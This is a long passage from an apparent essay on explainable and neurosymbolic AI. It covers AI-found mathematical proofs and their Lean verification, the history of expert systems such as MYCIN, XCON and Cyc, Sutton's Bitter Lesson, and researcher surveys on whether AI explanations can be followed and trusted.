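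Language models can also solve research problems this way. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved the long-standing conjecture about the answer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI designed the model for general-purpose reasoning, not to search through proof strategies, and outside mathematicians checked the proof.

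So a model can find difficult proofs without a symbolic checker beside it. This supports Sutton's view that general methods overtake specialised ones. However, a checker may have contributed to the model's training. Marra and colleagues point out that developers of leading models use symbolic tools, such as theorem provers and proof checkers, to supervise training. A model that writes only English may therefore have gained some of its skill from formal proofs.

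A checker also removes the need to trust the model. Graders can read six olympiad solutions, but they can't keep up with a model that produces hundreds of long research papers. Most mathematicians used to skip formal proofs because they took too long to write, but Cook (September 2026) noted in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that several recent AI results had come with formal proofs.

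### Two proofs from autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can develop a singularity in finite time, a point where the equations no longer have a smooth solution. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, this settles statements C and D in the official description of the prize problem.

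Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". According to OpenAI figures quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the agents found the proof after about 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it. Lean's main contribution was therefore to certify an argument the agents had already found.

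The agents generated about 130 billion tokens to solve the problem. If a token averages four characters, reading them all would take about 900 years at the day-and-night pace that Suzuki and Wang assumed in their work on explanation length. Nobody could use the full record to understand how the agents found the proof. The proof is far shorter, and mathematicians can study it without knowing anything about the search.

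They may not be studying the argument that Lean checked, though. Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. The theorem is still proved if its Lean statement is the intended one, and people can check a statement much more easily than a whole proof. But somebody who trusts the written argument because Lean accepted the formal one could be relying on unverified reasoning. This would be another case of an explanation that differs from what the system did.

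Hansen also proves that no program can always resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose correctly, and that the task is even harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. This is a worst-case result, so it can't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. Hansen's examples of actual mistranslations are better evidence that the problem matters in practice.

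The other proof settled a conjecture by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster on random inputs. Most of the dramatic quantum speedups known rely on a rare pattern in the input. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose values stay between 0 and 1. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

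$$f(x)=0.1+0.5x_4+0.2x_1x_2+0.1x_3.$$

The influence of a bit is the average squared change in $f$ when that bit flips. Bit 4 always changes $f$ by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Bit 1 changes $f$ by 0.2, but only when bit 2 is 1, so its influence is $0.04\times0.5=0.02$. Bit 2 also has an influence of 0.02, and bit 3 has an influence of 0.01. The theorem guarantees that if $f$ has variance $v$ and degree $d$, at least one bit has an influence no smaller than a fixed power of $v/d$, however many bits there are.

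This lets an ordinary computer imitate a quantum one. After a quantum computer reads its input $T$ times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of this kind, of degree at most $2T$. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the result hardly depends on the remaining bits. In the example, reading bit 4 alone removes 86% of the variance. The number of bits the ordinary computer must read grows only as a fixed power of $T$, so on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer can't have an exponential advantage in the number of reads.

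Physical Superintelligence, a startup, found the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with its own research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read the proof and wrote an exposition of it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons for believing the result: the Lean certificate, and human experts having gone over the proof and understood it. He had not yet understood the proof himself.

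### Correct proofs that nobody understands

A checked proof doesn't automatically provide that kind of understanding. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, some with Lean certificates. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs appeared to have been understood by anyone yet.

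Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for many years. Even with the Lean certificate, she found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help. It relied on a strange recursive construction, and its citations were often irrelevant. When she asked GPT-6 Astra to state what one component achieved, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper. She suspected that a more natural proof might exist. These were first impressions from a single evening, and experts may find the proof clearer once they have worked through it.

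For some problems, understanding matters more than the answer. In a post a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026), a mathematician who has worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, argued that knowing whether the equations can break down would not radically change weather forecasting or climate models. Engineers already know from experience what fluid simulations can and can't do. The problem was valuable mainly because mathematicians expected to develop new ideas while solving it. Tao worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further progress.

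Mathematicians can later close part of the gap between verifying a proof and explaining it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used language models to prove that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, break down under a smooth outside force. Scientific American reports that they verified the proof in Lean, but its English explanation was still poor. By November, they and Matei Coiculescu had written a human-readable proof for the harder case with no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) put it first in a list of new results ordered by how "digested" they were.

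The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, treat the lack of understanding as a practical problem. In explaining their rules for 2027, they point out that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. People who write papers this way might then be unable to answer basic questions about them at the conference.

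Each submission therefore needs a video, usually 20 to 30 minutes, in which an author explains the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but the STOC video instructions require an author to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. According to the STOC call for papers, the committee can also reject papers without a full review if they are too hard to follow.

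*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, predicts that the video will show whether at least one author understands the paper. It also warns that judging papers by their videos could hurt authors who aren't native English speakers.

The rules show that 99 experts in a field built on proofs no longer take a correct proof as evidence that its authors understand it. The committee doesn't estimate how many authors fail to understand their own papers. The number of papers adds to the problem. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 has 1,665, even though each author could appear on no more than five.

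### Software, where tests do the checking

AI agents that write software test and revise their programs much as the puzzle solvers do. People can read the finished code to see what the program will do, look for mistakes, and fix the lines responsible.

Tests are a weaker check than proofs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible inputs, and a million tests cover only one in 18 trillion of them. Programmers can instead prove that a program is correct for every input. Hubert and colleagues mention CompCert, a C compiler, as an example of formally verified critical software, but note that such successes usually take extensive work by experts.

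A proof can show that a program meets a requirement, but the requirement itself may be inadequate. For example, if a sorting function is only required to output numbers that are each at least as large as the one before, a function that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. Also requiring the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input fixes the mistake, but somebody has to notice that this condition is missing.

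Code can also store what people or AI systems have learned. While building AlphaProof, the researchers added about 100 elementary theorems and some reusable tactics to its Lean environment. Many are now part of Mathlib, Lean's public library, where anyone can read, check and use them in new proofs. AlphaProof's proofs are readable, but most of the expertise it uses to produce them is not, because the network's weights hold its skill at choosing the next step and whatever it learns from variants of a hard problem.

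AI may also produce code faster than people can check it, and even readable code explains little if nobody has time to read it. Suppose a firm's developers use AI to propose twice as many code changes, and the share that the firm later reverses doesn't rise. That would be a good sign for quality, but a firm reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, and the share wouldn't show whether the developers still understood the code.

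### When correctness has no precise definition

All these successes depend on a precise standard of correctness. Mathematics uses a formal statement and the rules of logic, while software uses tests or a formal specification. Marra and colleagues warn that guarantees about a hybrid system apply to what its users want only if the specification captures it and the system's symbols have their intended meanings.

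Medicine, law and policy have precise standards for some tasks. A program can check that a prescription doesn't exceed the maximum dose for a patient's weight, that a court filing meets its deadline, or that the figures in a budget add up. It can't check in the same way whether the doctor chose the right drug, whether a driver took "reasonable care", or whether a budget funds the right things. People disagree about some of these questions even when they have all the facts.

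Translation errors also matter more outside mathematics. AlphaProof could learn from mistranslated problems because any formal statement was useful for practice. If a hospital's program contains a mistranslated safety rule, it may prove that its decisions comply with the wrong rule. Lawmakers sometimes leave a term vague on purpose so courts can apply it to cases nobody foresaw, and a precise formal version would remove that flexibility.

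The lack of a precise standard also makes training harder. Lean reliably checked every proof AlphaProof completed, within minutes or hours, for as many problems as the researchers could generate. A doctor may wait months to see whether a treatment worked, and even then can't know what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. A hybrid system for medicine would have to learn from far fewer and less certain results.

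When engineers can't certify a whole system, Marra and colleagues suggest certifying individual components, calculating bounds on the probability of an error, or giving guarantees that hold only under stated conditions. For example, a hospital could prove that its software calculates doses correctly from a patient's recorded weight, while doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis and for checking the recorded weight.

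## The record of earlier projects

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, was one of the first attempts to put medical judgement into explicit rules. It advised doctors on treating serious infections. It was an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to one narrow task.

A typical MYCIN rule applied to patients with a primary infection of the blood. If the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the organism had probably entered through the gut, the rule gave moderately strong evidence (0.7 on a scale up to 1) for a particular type of bacteria. The doctor could type "WHY" when the program asked a question to see which rule would use the answer, or "HOW" to see the rules that had led to a conclusion. These explanations were faithful because the program printed the rules it had used.

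### MYCIN and XCON

MYCIN also performed well. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult cases of meningitis. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had received, and the others came from seven Stanford doctors and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

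The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism, while the student missed three. But the test had only ten cases, and MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The test supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good as specialists at this task, but not that it was better.

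MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept the program, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible. Its rules also needed continual updating as researchers reported new uses and side effects of drugs, according to *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* (1980).

The explanations were also limited. A doctor could see that MYCIN had used a rule, but the rule didn't include the biology that made it true. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe programs of this kind as relying mostly on ready-made tactics instead of first principles, and often lacking any statement of the limits of their knowledge.

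XCON had no trouble finding users. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers in many configurations and had to work out which parts each order needed. It had tried and failed to write a conventional program for this. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy, and it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

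The difficulty with XCON was maintenance. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 changes every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC developed a new rule language in which to write its successor. Anyone could read a single XCON rule, but the effects of changing it were harder to predict because each rule acted on results produced by other rules.

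### Cyc's plan

Expert systems also failed abruptly outside their subject. In an example adapted from *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper from the Cyc project, a program that diagnoses skin diseases has no rule that inanimate objects don't get diseases. The computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to supply this missing common sense. His team planned to write it down by hand, in a formal language, until the system had enough knowledge to learn the rest by itself.

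In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to work through a one-volume encyclopedia, encoding both what each article stated and what its author assumed readers already knew. They illustrate how much readers are assumed to know with two sentences, one saying that Napoleon died on St Helena and the next that Wellington was saddened. To connect them, a program must be given the facts that people must be alive to hear news, that news of famous people travels, and that old enemies take an interest in each other. The team also entered a rough hierarchy of human motives to explain why anybody would pass the news on.

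Lenat and colleagues estimated that entering the encyclopedia's roughly 30,000 articles would take about 150 person-years, at one paragraph per person per day. In 1985, each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries. They expected that after the first few thousand articles, this would fall to about one new entry for every ten, and they described what they would have to rethink if it didn't.

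| Date | Hand-written assertions | Effort so far | Expected next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | just starting | just starting | most of a desk encyclopedia within about ten years |
| 1995 | about 1 million | about 100 person-years | large advances in learning and language understanding within ten years |
| 2023 | tens of millions | 2,000 person-years | combination with large language models |

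Estimates of how much knowledge was needed kept rising. In Wired's *CYC-O*, an interviewer reminded Lenat that the estimate had gone from 1 million rules to 2 million and then 4 million. Lenat replied that the team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are", and that 20 to 40 million more items would have to go in over the next decade.

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, had expected the first million assertions to form a critical mass, after which the system could collect further knowledge by reading and learning, starting in the mid-1990s. Output per person-year suggests that this didn't happen. By 1995, the team had written about 10,000 assertions per person-year. Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the final total at 30 million rules and the cost at $200 million, or about 15,000 rules per person-year. These are round numbers, and the staff also built software, but a system that had started to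 teach itself should have produced a much larger increase. In 2023, people were still checking every assertion by hand.

### How Cyc reasoned

Cyc's language was far more expressive than those of most symbolic systems. It could represent, for example, what one government wants another to believe. General reasoning in this language was extremely slow, as one would expect from Levesque and Brachman's work. To speed it up, the team stored the same knowledge in several forms and wrote a fast special-purpose reasoner for each common type of problem.

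One such module handles relations that chain together, such as physical location. To decide whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links, from city to state to country and so on. The module works out all the chains in advance and then looks up the answer. Another module balances chemical equations. Lenat and Marcus (2023) report in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that Cyc had 20 of these modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When a new application ran too slowly, the team often showed Cyc's reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and wrote another module based on their answers.

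The general theorem prover remained as a last resort until Lenat noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team then switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. This is strong practical evidence that general-purpose reasoning over a very large, expressive rule base doesn't work. Cyc often produced arguments of a hundred steps in seconds, which is evidence that special-purpose methods can make such a rule base usable, but people had to find each of those methods. Cyc also wasn't guaranteed to find every conclusion that followed from its rules, so a failure to find an argument didn't prove that none existed.

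Cyc kept a complete record of each argument, including the source of every fact and rule. It also weighed arguments against each other, because nearly all its rules had exceptions. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, one argument is that Fred speaks Spanish at home because most Spaniards do. The other is that he speaks Basque because he lives in Vitoria, where the example says most people speak Basque. Cyc ranks the second argument higher because it is more specific, and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. In fact, most people in Vitoria speak Spanish. Although the example is only an illustration, it shows that a fully recorded argument can still rest on a false premise, and that the record lets a reader find that premise.

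Long arguments also become less reliable when each step is only usually true. If each of 100 steps has a 0.99 probability of holding, independently of the others, the probability that they all hold is only $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains can lead to errors, and suggest using language models to check conclusions that sound unlike anything people have written.

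### What Cyc achieved

Cyc found customers. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among those that sought its help. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project to find patients for clinical studies, in which doctors would type requests in ordinary language and see the chain of reasoning behind each match. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, told Stanford Magazine that techniques that grew out of the project, such as ways of representing context, now affect most people's lives.

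These achievements are much smaller than the general intelligence Lenat was aiming for. Liu calls Cyc a failure and finds no evidence that it ever had general intelligence. Lenat and Marcus describe the system much more favourably, but they concede that often its knowledge was too narrow, its language skills too weak and its reasoning too slow. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American that trying to turn common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea", partly because everyday rules have so many exceptions.

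Secrecy makes it hard to tell how much of this was the fault of the approach. Cycorp, the company that ran the project, kept most of the system closed and didn't demonstrate its abilities on public benchmarks. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be why Cyc had so little influence on AI research. An open project might have found more uses or attracted people who could fix its weaknesses. But it would still have had to pay for the hand-written assertions, and when Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell.

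### DARPA's programme

By the mid-2010s, neural networks had overtaken rule-based systems at many tasks, and researchers had turned from writing readable knowledge to explaining learned models. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran a programme on this from 2017 to 2021. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists what users should be able to find out from a system, including why it did something, why it didn't do something else, and when they can trust it.

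DARPA funded work on more explainable models, interfaces for presenting the explanations, and the psychology of explanation. Some teams changed how neural networks learned so that their internal features would be easier to explain. Others built models with a readable structure or fitted a simpler model to an opaque one's behaviour. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) set two kinds of test problem, data analysis and autonomous systems, so that teams could measure whether explanations helped people do a job.

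The programme's managers reviewed the results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. Reading an explanation also takes effort, which could make people perform worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI system was wrong.

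The managers had initially assumed, as was common, that more explainable models would be less accurate. They concluded that this wasn't always so, because training a model to produce explanations gives it extra information to learn from and can improve its answers. They found no single method that suited all users and tasks.

These results are encouraging evidence that explanations can be useful, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the programme's goal as helping users understand and appropriately trust AI systems. A study of how well people perform with an explanation can't establish that the explanation is true, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of misleading highlights showed. The programme also ended before the reasoning models of 2026 existed, so its accuracy results come from much weaker systems.

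### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) offers a general explanation for why projects like Cyc disappoint. Researchers usually plan as if computing power will stay the same, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and over a period slightly longer than a typical project, methods that can use much more of it overtake those that depend on human knowledge.

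The essay gives four main cases:

- In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in the 1970s, and neural networks later went further in the same direction.
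- In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

Sutton sees a pattern in these cases. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning. He also argues that the contents of minds, even seemingly simple ideas such as space and objects, are too complex for anyone to write down. He concludes that engineers should build in only the methods that let a system discover these ideas itself.

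Cyc and the hand-written Go and vision programs fit this account closely. Some evidence beyond Sutton's own examples also supports it. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* describes a study of reinforcement learning in which general methods for stabilising training clearly outperformed improvements designed for that field. It also cites a review of 20 years of computer-vision papers, which found that they adhered strongly to Sutton's principles. This is weaker evidence, because papers reflect what researchers chose to work on as well as what performed best.

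### Testing the argument

Sutton chose the cases to illustrate a lesson, so they can't show how often it holds. In XCON, human knowledge worked well, at least for a while. Its rules let it recognise what to do next with little search, and it succeeded where DEC's ordinary programming had failed. Sutton's essay does accept that human knowledge helps in the short term. A company that saves $25 million a year may reasonably care more about the short term than about which method will work best in 20 years.

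Sutton also judges all four cases by performance alone. A chess program that wins but can't explain its moves counts as a complete success, and the essay doesn't discuss explanation. Even if Sutton is right about performance, a readable system could still be worth building.

The winning systems also had built-in structure. The chess and Go programs searched using the rules of the game, and Sutton notes that modern vision networks have convolution built in, which means they apply the same small pattern detector across the whole image. None of these structures limits how much a system can gain from more computing. This makes Stockfish a weaker counterexample than Sutton's critics suggest, since searching a tree of moves is one of the two methods his essay recommends.

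Proof checkers are consistent with Sutton's argument for a similar reason. People wrote Lean's kernel by hand, but it contains no guidance on how to find proofs, and a system can learn from as many checked attempts as its developers can afford to run. The success of provers such as AlphaProof is therefore evidence for combining learning with exact checking. Cyc, by contrast, grew only as fast as people could write its millions of assertions.

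Rules written by a language model are harder to classify. Sutton wants systems "that can discover like we can", and a model that proposes thousands of programs, tests them and keeps the best is discovering something. With more computing, it can generate more candidates, as in the ARC-AGI contests. In Scientific American, Sutton objected to elements that are "more manually crafted", but most of these rules are not made by hand.

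But even when the model writes the rules, people constrain it by choosing the language it uses and requiring the result to be readable. If the knowledge behind the best answers is as complex as Sutton believes, a model that has to express it readably will either leave some out or produce far more rules than anyone can follow. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the price of computing, and it agrees with the theorems about explanation length. It is a more serious objection to explainable systems than the history of chess.

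### When rules become cheap to write

Lenat and Marcus had already asked GPT-3, a much earlier language model, to translate an English question into Cyc's language. The result looked nearly right, but it described a date as touching a blue object and misused several relations. They thought it might still be useful, because Cyc could repair a garbled translation more easily than produce one from scratch. They proposed translating large amounts of text this way, with Cyc checking whether it could already prove or disprove each new statement.

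Language models in 2026 write formal language far better than GPT-3 did, so the effort of writing rules is now a poor reason to expect a new project to fall short as Cyc did. They can also interpret ordinary questions, which was one of Cyc's main weaknesses, and write special-purpose reasoning programs of the kind Cyc's engineers had to design one at a time.

Checking the rules would still take people a lot of time. If a model wrote 30 million rules and a person could check each one in a minute, checking them all would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 person-years, an eighth of the labour that went into Cyc. If half the rules then changed every year, as XCON's did, checking the changes would take another 125 person-years annually. Common sense changes more slowly than a computer catalogue, but medical guidelines and tax law may not. An AI system could do the checking instead, but people would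 then have to decide how far to trust a checker whose reasoning they can't read.

Checking rules one at a time would also miss the interactions between rules, which made XCON hard to maintain. Making rules easy to produce could worsen this problem by letting a rule base grow faster than anyone can understand it. Automated tests would catch only some of the bad interactions.

One of Cyc's later projects avoided much of this by using the rules for a narrower purpose. Working with the Cleveland Clinic, Cycorp started from statistical links, many of them noise, between patients' mutations and their diseases. Cyc then looked for a chain of biological steps that could account for each link. For example, a mutation might affect a nearby gene, whose protein eventually interferes with bone renewal. A proposed chain usually predicted something else about the patient, such as a slightly raised level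 of vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records. According to Lenat and Marcus, explaining a given link was exponentially faster than asking Cyc to propose plausible chains without guidance. Many hybrids now divide the work in the same way, with a learned model proposing answers and explicit reasoning testing them.

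## What researchers say in surveys and reviews

Lenat's forecasts for Cyc reflected his hopes for his own project. Surveys collect the expectations of hundreds of researchers, most of whom have less at stake in any one system.

### Whether users will know the true reasons

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied, 15% of those contacted. Of these, 912 answered a question about whether users of "typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028" would be able to know the true reasons for a particular choice, meaning that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. The median answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability of 10% to 40%. Only 20% of respondents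 thought the chance was better than even.

This definition covers both followability and faithfulness, so the survey question is unusually close to the question of whether explainable reasoning systems can be built. But respondents were predicting what typical systems would offer, not what engineers could build. Someone who thought readable systems were feasible but unprofitable might also have answered "unlikely".

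About 650 respondents estimated the chance that at least some leading systems in 2043 "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions". Their median answer was "even chance", or 40% to 60%. They may have expected 15 more years of research to help, or thought the standard was easier to meet for "at least some" systems than for "typical" ones.

With 912 answers, random sampling error on the 20% figure is about three percentage points either way. The 85% who didn't reply are a bigger source of uncertainty, although Grace and colleagues looked for signs of response bias and found none large enough to change the results much.

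Wording also had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Some respondents gave the year by which they saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answers put the same point 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for an even chance was 2116 instead of 2047.

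AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 answers in December 2024 and an FAQ on its methods in October 2025, but neither was a new survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result concerns the pace of AI, and researchers could hold this view whatever they expected of explainable AI.

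### How much symbolic AI researchers expect to need

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. It received 475 responses, about 20% from students. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. The report's introduction doesn't give the number of people invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate from it.

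Respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, or roughly 260 people, and 79% of these said the topic was relevant to their own research. Their answers included the following:

| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Integrating learning and reasoning is very important | 76.9% |
| To count as reasoning, a process must be able to provide explanations | 72.5% |
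| Explainability and verifiability are very important | 71.7% |
| Human-level reasoning needs at least 50% symbolic techniques | 61.8% |
| To count as reasoning, a process must guarantee correct results | 37.4% |
| To count as reasoning, a process must use a formal system and solver | 23.7% |

The 61.8% figure is the most relevant to hybrids, but it is hard to interpret because nobody knows how to measure a percentage of symbolic techniques. For example, AlphaProof is almost entirely neural by size, but it needed Lean to check its proofs.

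The answer options may also have affected the result. The other 38.2% of respondents chose 25% or less, so there was apparently no option between 25% and 50%. Only 24.8% chose 75% or more. The majority therefore depends on the 37% who chose at least 50% but less than 75%, and some of them might have chosen 40% if they could.

TechSpot reports that in the AAAI survey, 76% thought adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across different situations as well as people can. Scientific American says respondents were asked whether neural networks alone would be enough. These claims differ because a new type of neural network would go beyond scaling current models, and a current language model that runs Python code is not a neural network alone. The 76% probably doesn't represent all 475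 respondents, since participation varied by theme. Only 36% answered the questions on *AI Perception vs. Reality*, for example.

In the survey's section on trustworthiness, 70% of respondents rated enabling models to describe their reasoning as important or very important, and 61% said the same of using understandable models instead of neural networks. The preference for self-description is questionable because the planted-hint experiments showed that models often leave out influences that changed their answers. In the same section, 59% of respondents agreed that trustworthiness, as currently formulated, is ill-defined.

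### Sutton, Marcus and Kaelbling

Sutton opposes adding hand-crafted symbolic parts because he expects methods that make better use of growing computing power to overtake them. According to Scientific American, LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Taken literally, that is wrong, since DeepProbLog trains its neural network through logical rules. LeCun may have meant that symbolic methods and neural networks don't combine well at scale, which would be harder to refute.

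The cognitive scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus is among the best-known advocates of hybrids. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that reliable answers about objects in the world require world models, which hybrids can provide. They list several weaknesses of purely neural systems:

- They struggle with reasoning that has many nested parts, and they confuse correlation with causation.
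- They need a lot of data and can't easily take in expert knowledge.
- They can produce outputs that break known constraints, which is dangerous in safety-critical uses.
- They do worse when conditions differ from their training data.
- People can't see how they reach their answers.

Belle and Marcus's case for combining neural networks with symbols is mostly about reliability. They are more tentative about explanation, writing that symbols would "possibly aid in transparency". They also acknowledge that these hybrids are complicated to build, and that a network may break rules it was trained to follow or learn something its designers didn't intend. They conclude that hybrids are probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

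Leslie Kaelbling, the roboticist who criticised Cyc, thinks arguing over which side is right is a distraction. "I'm a magpie," she told Nature, meaning that she will use anything that improves her robots. She thinks symbolic knowledge makes reasoning more efficient because a robot can apply what it learned in one situation to another. But it also makes the robot less accurate where rules have many exceptions, so she would add symbols only where they help. Her former student Jiayuan Mao has some evidence for this view. Mao's hybrid system did much better than a neural system at guiding a robot that met unfamiliar objects while washing dishes or making tea.

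Kaelbling's approach lets engineers settle the question one task at a time, but they judge a component by how well the robot performs. An engineer who followed the approach strictly would replace a readable component with an opaque one that worked better. Mao's longer-term goal could also make explanation harder. She hopes that systems will invent their own symbols and go beyond what people know, but people would have to learn those symbols to follow the systems' reasoning.

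### What reviewers count as evidence

Reviews of published work can show whether experiments support such opinions. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, covers work from 2020 to mid-2026 and sorts it by what the symbolic part is supposed to improve: performance, understandability, reliability or ethics. They coded 152 papers and recorded 313 separate contributions. They label each benefit as measured, formally proved within a stated scope, only claimed, or not evaluated, so a paper can't count as evidence for understandability just because its system contains rules.

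They also limit which systems qualify. Retrieving documents, calling a tool or writing out reasoning in English does not alone make a language model count as neurosymbolic evidence. The system has to produce something like a formal query, program or proof, and explicit operations have to run or check it. Belle and Marcus use a looser definition. They count the code interpreters inside language-model systems as a neurosymbolic approach, and set aside whether a Python interpreter qualifies in the same way as a logic solver. Under their definition, many 2026 AI agents are hybrids, so the agents' performance supports Marcus's side. But meeting such a broad definition is little evidence that people can follow an agent's reasoning.

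Mättas and colleagues mention experiments in which language models did worse on school mathematics problems after researchers changed the wording but not the logic. They use these results to explain why symbolic structure matters, but don't count them as evidence for hybrids because the experiments tested only neural systems. That rule is sensible, and it reveals a gap in Belle and Marcus's argument, because a list of what neural networks do badly doesn't establish that hybrids do it better.

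They looked for papers with an empirical or formal evaluation and excluded position papers without a concrete contribution, so the share of measured benefits they counted should be higher than in the field as a whole. Reviewers find it hard to compare results because research groups use different tasks, data and measures and don't always release their code. An earlier systematic review, by Colelough and Regli, considered only papers with available code.

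Dhayalkar, in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, reviews the same field and is more critical of its claims. Dhayalkar finds performance gains on particular tasks but few general principles for when adding logic helps. Strict rules can make a system less accurate if they are badly specified. Researchers also credit hybrids with a better ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways, but they haven't established which symbolic feature causes the improvement.

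Dhayalkar points out that a network could explain its answer with a logical formula that matches the answer but wasn't used to reach it. The usual evaluations don't test for this directly, so Dhayalkar wants researchers to measure how much an explanation limits what the system could do in altered situations.

### What the field lists as missing

In July 2025, 34 specialists met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to discuss neurosymbolic AI. *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, their report (Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues), describes hybrids as "inherently partially explainable" because people can inspect the symbolic part. But it calls research on explainable hybrids "clearly still exploratory", with many methods under trial and too little rigorous validation. The participants work in this field and have reason to promote it, so their criticisms are more persuasive than their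 optimism.

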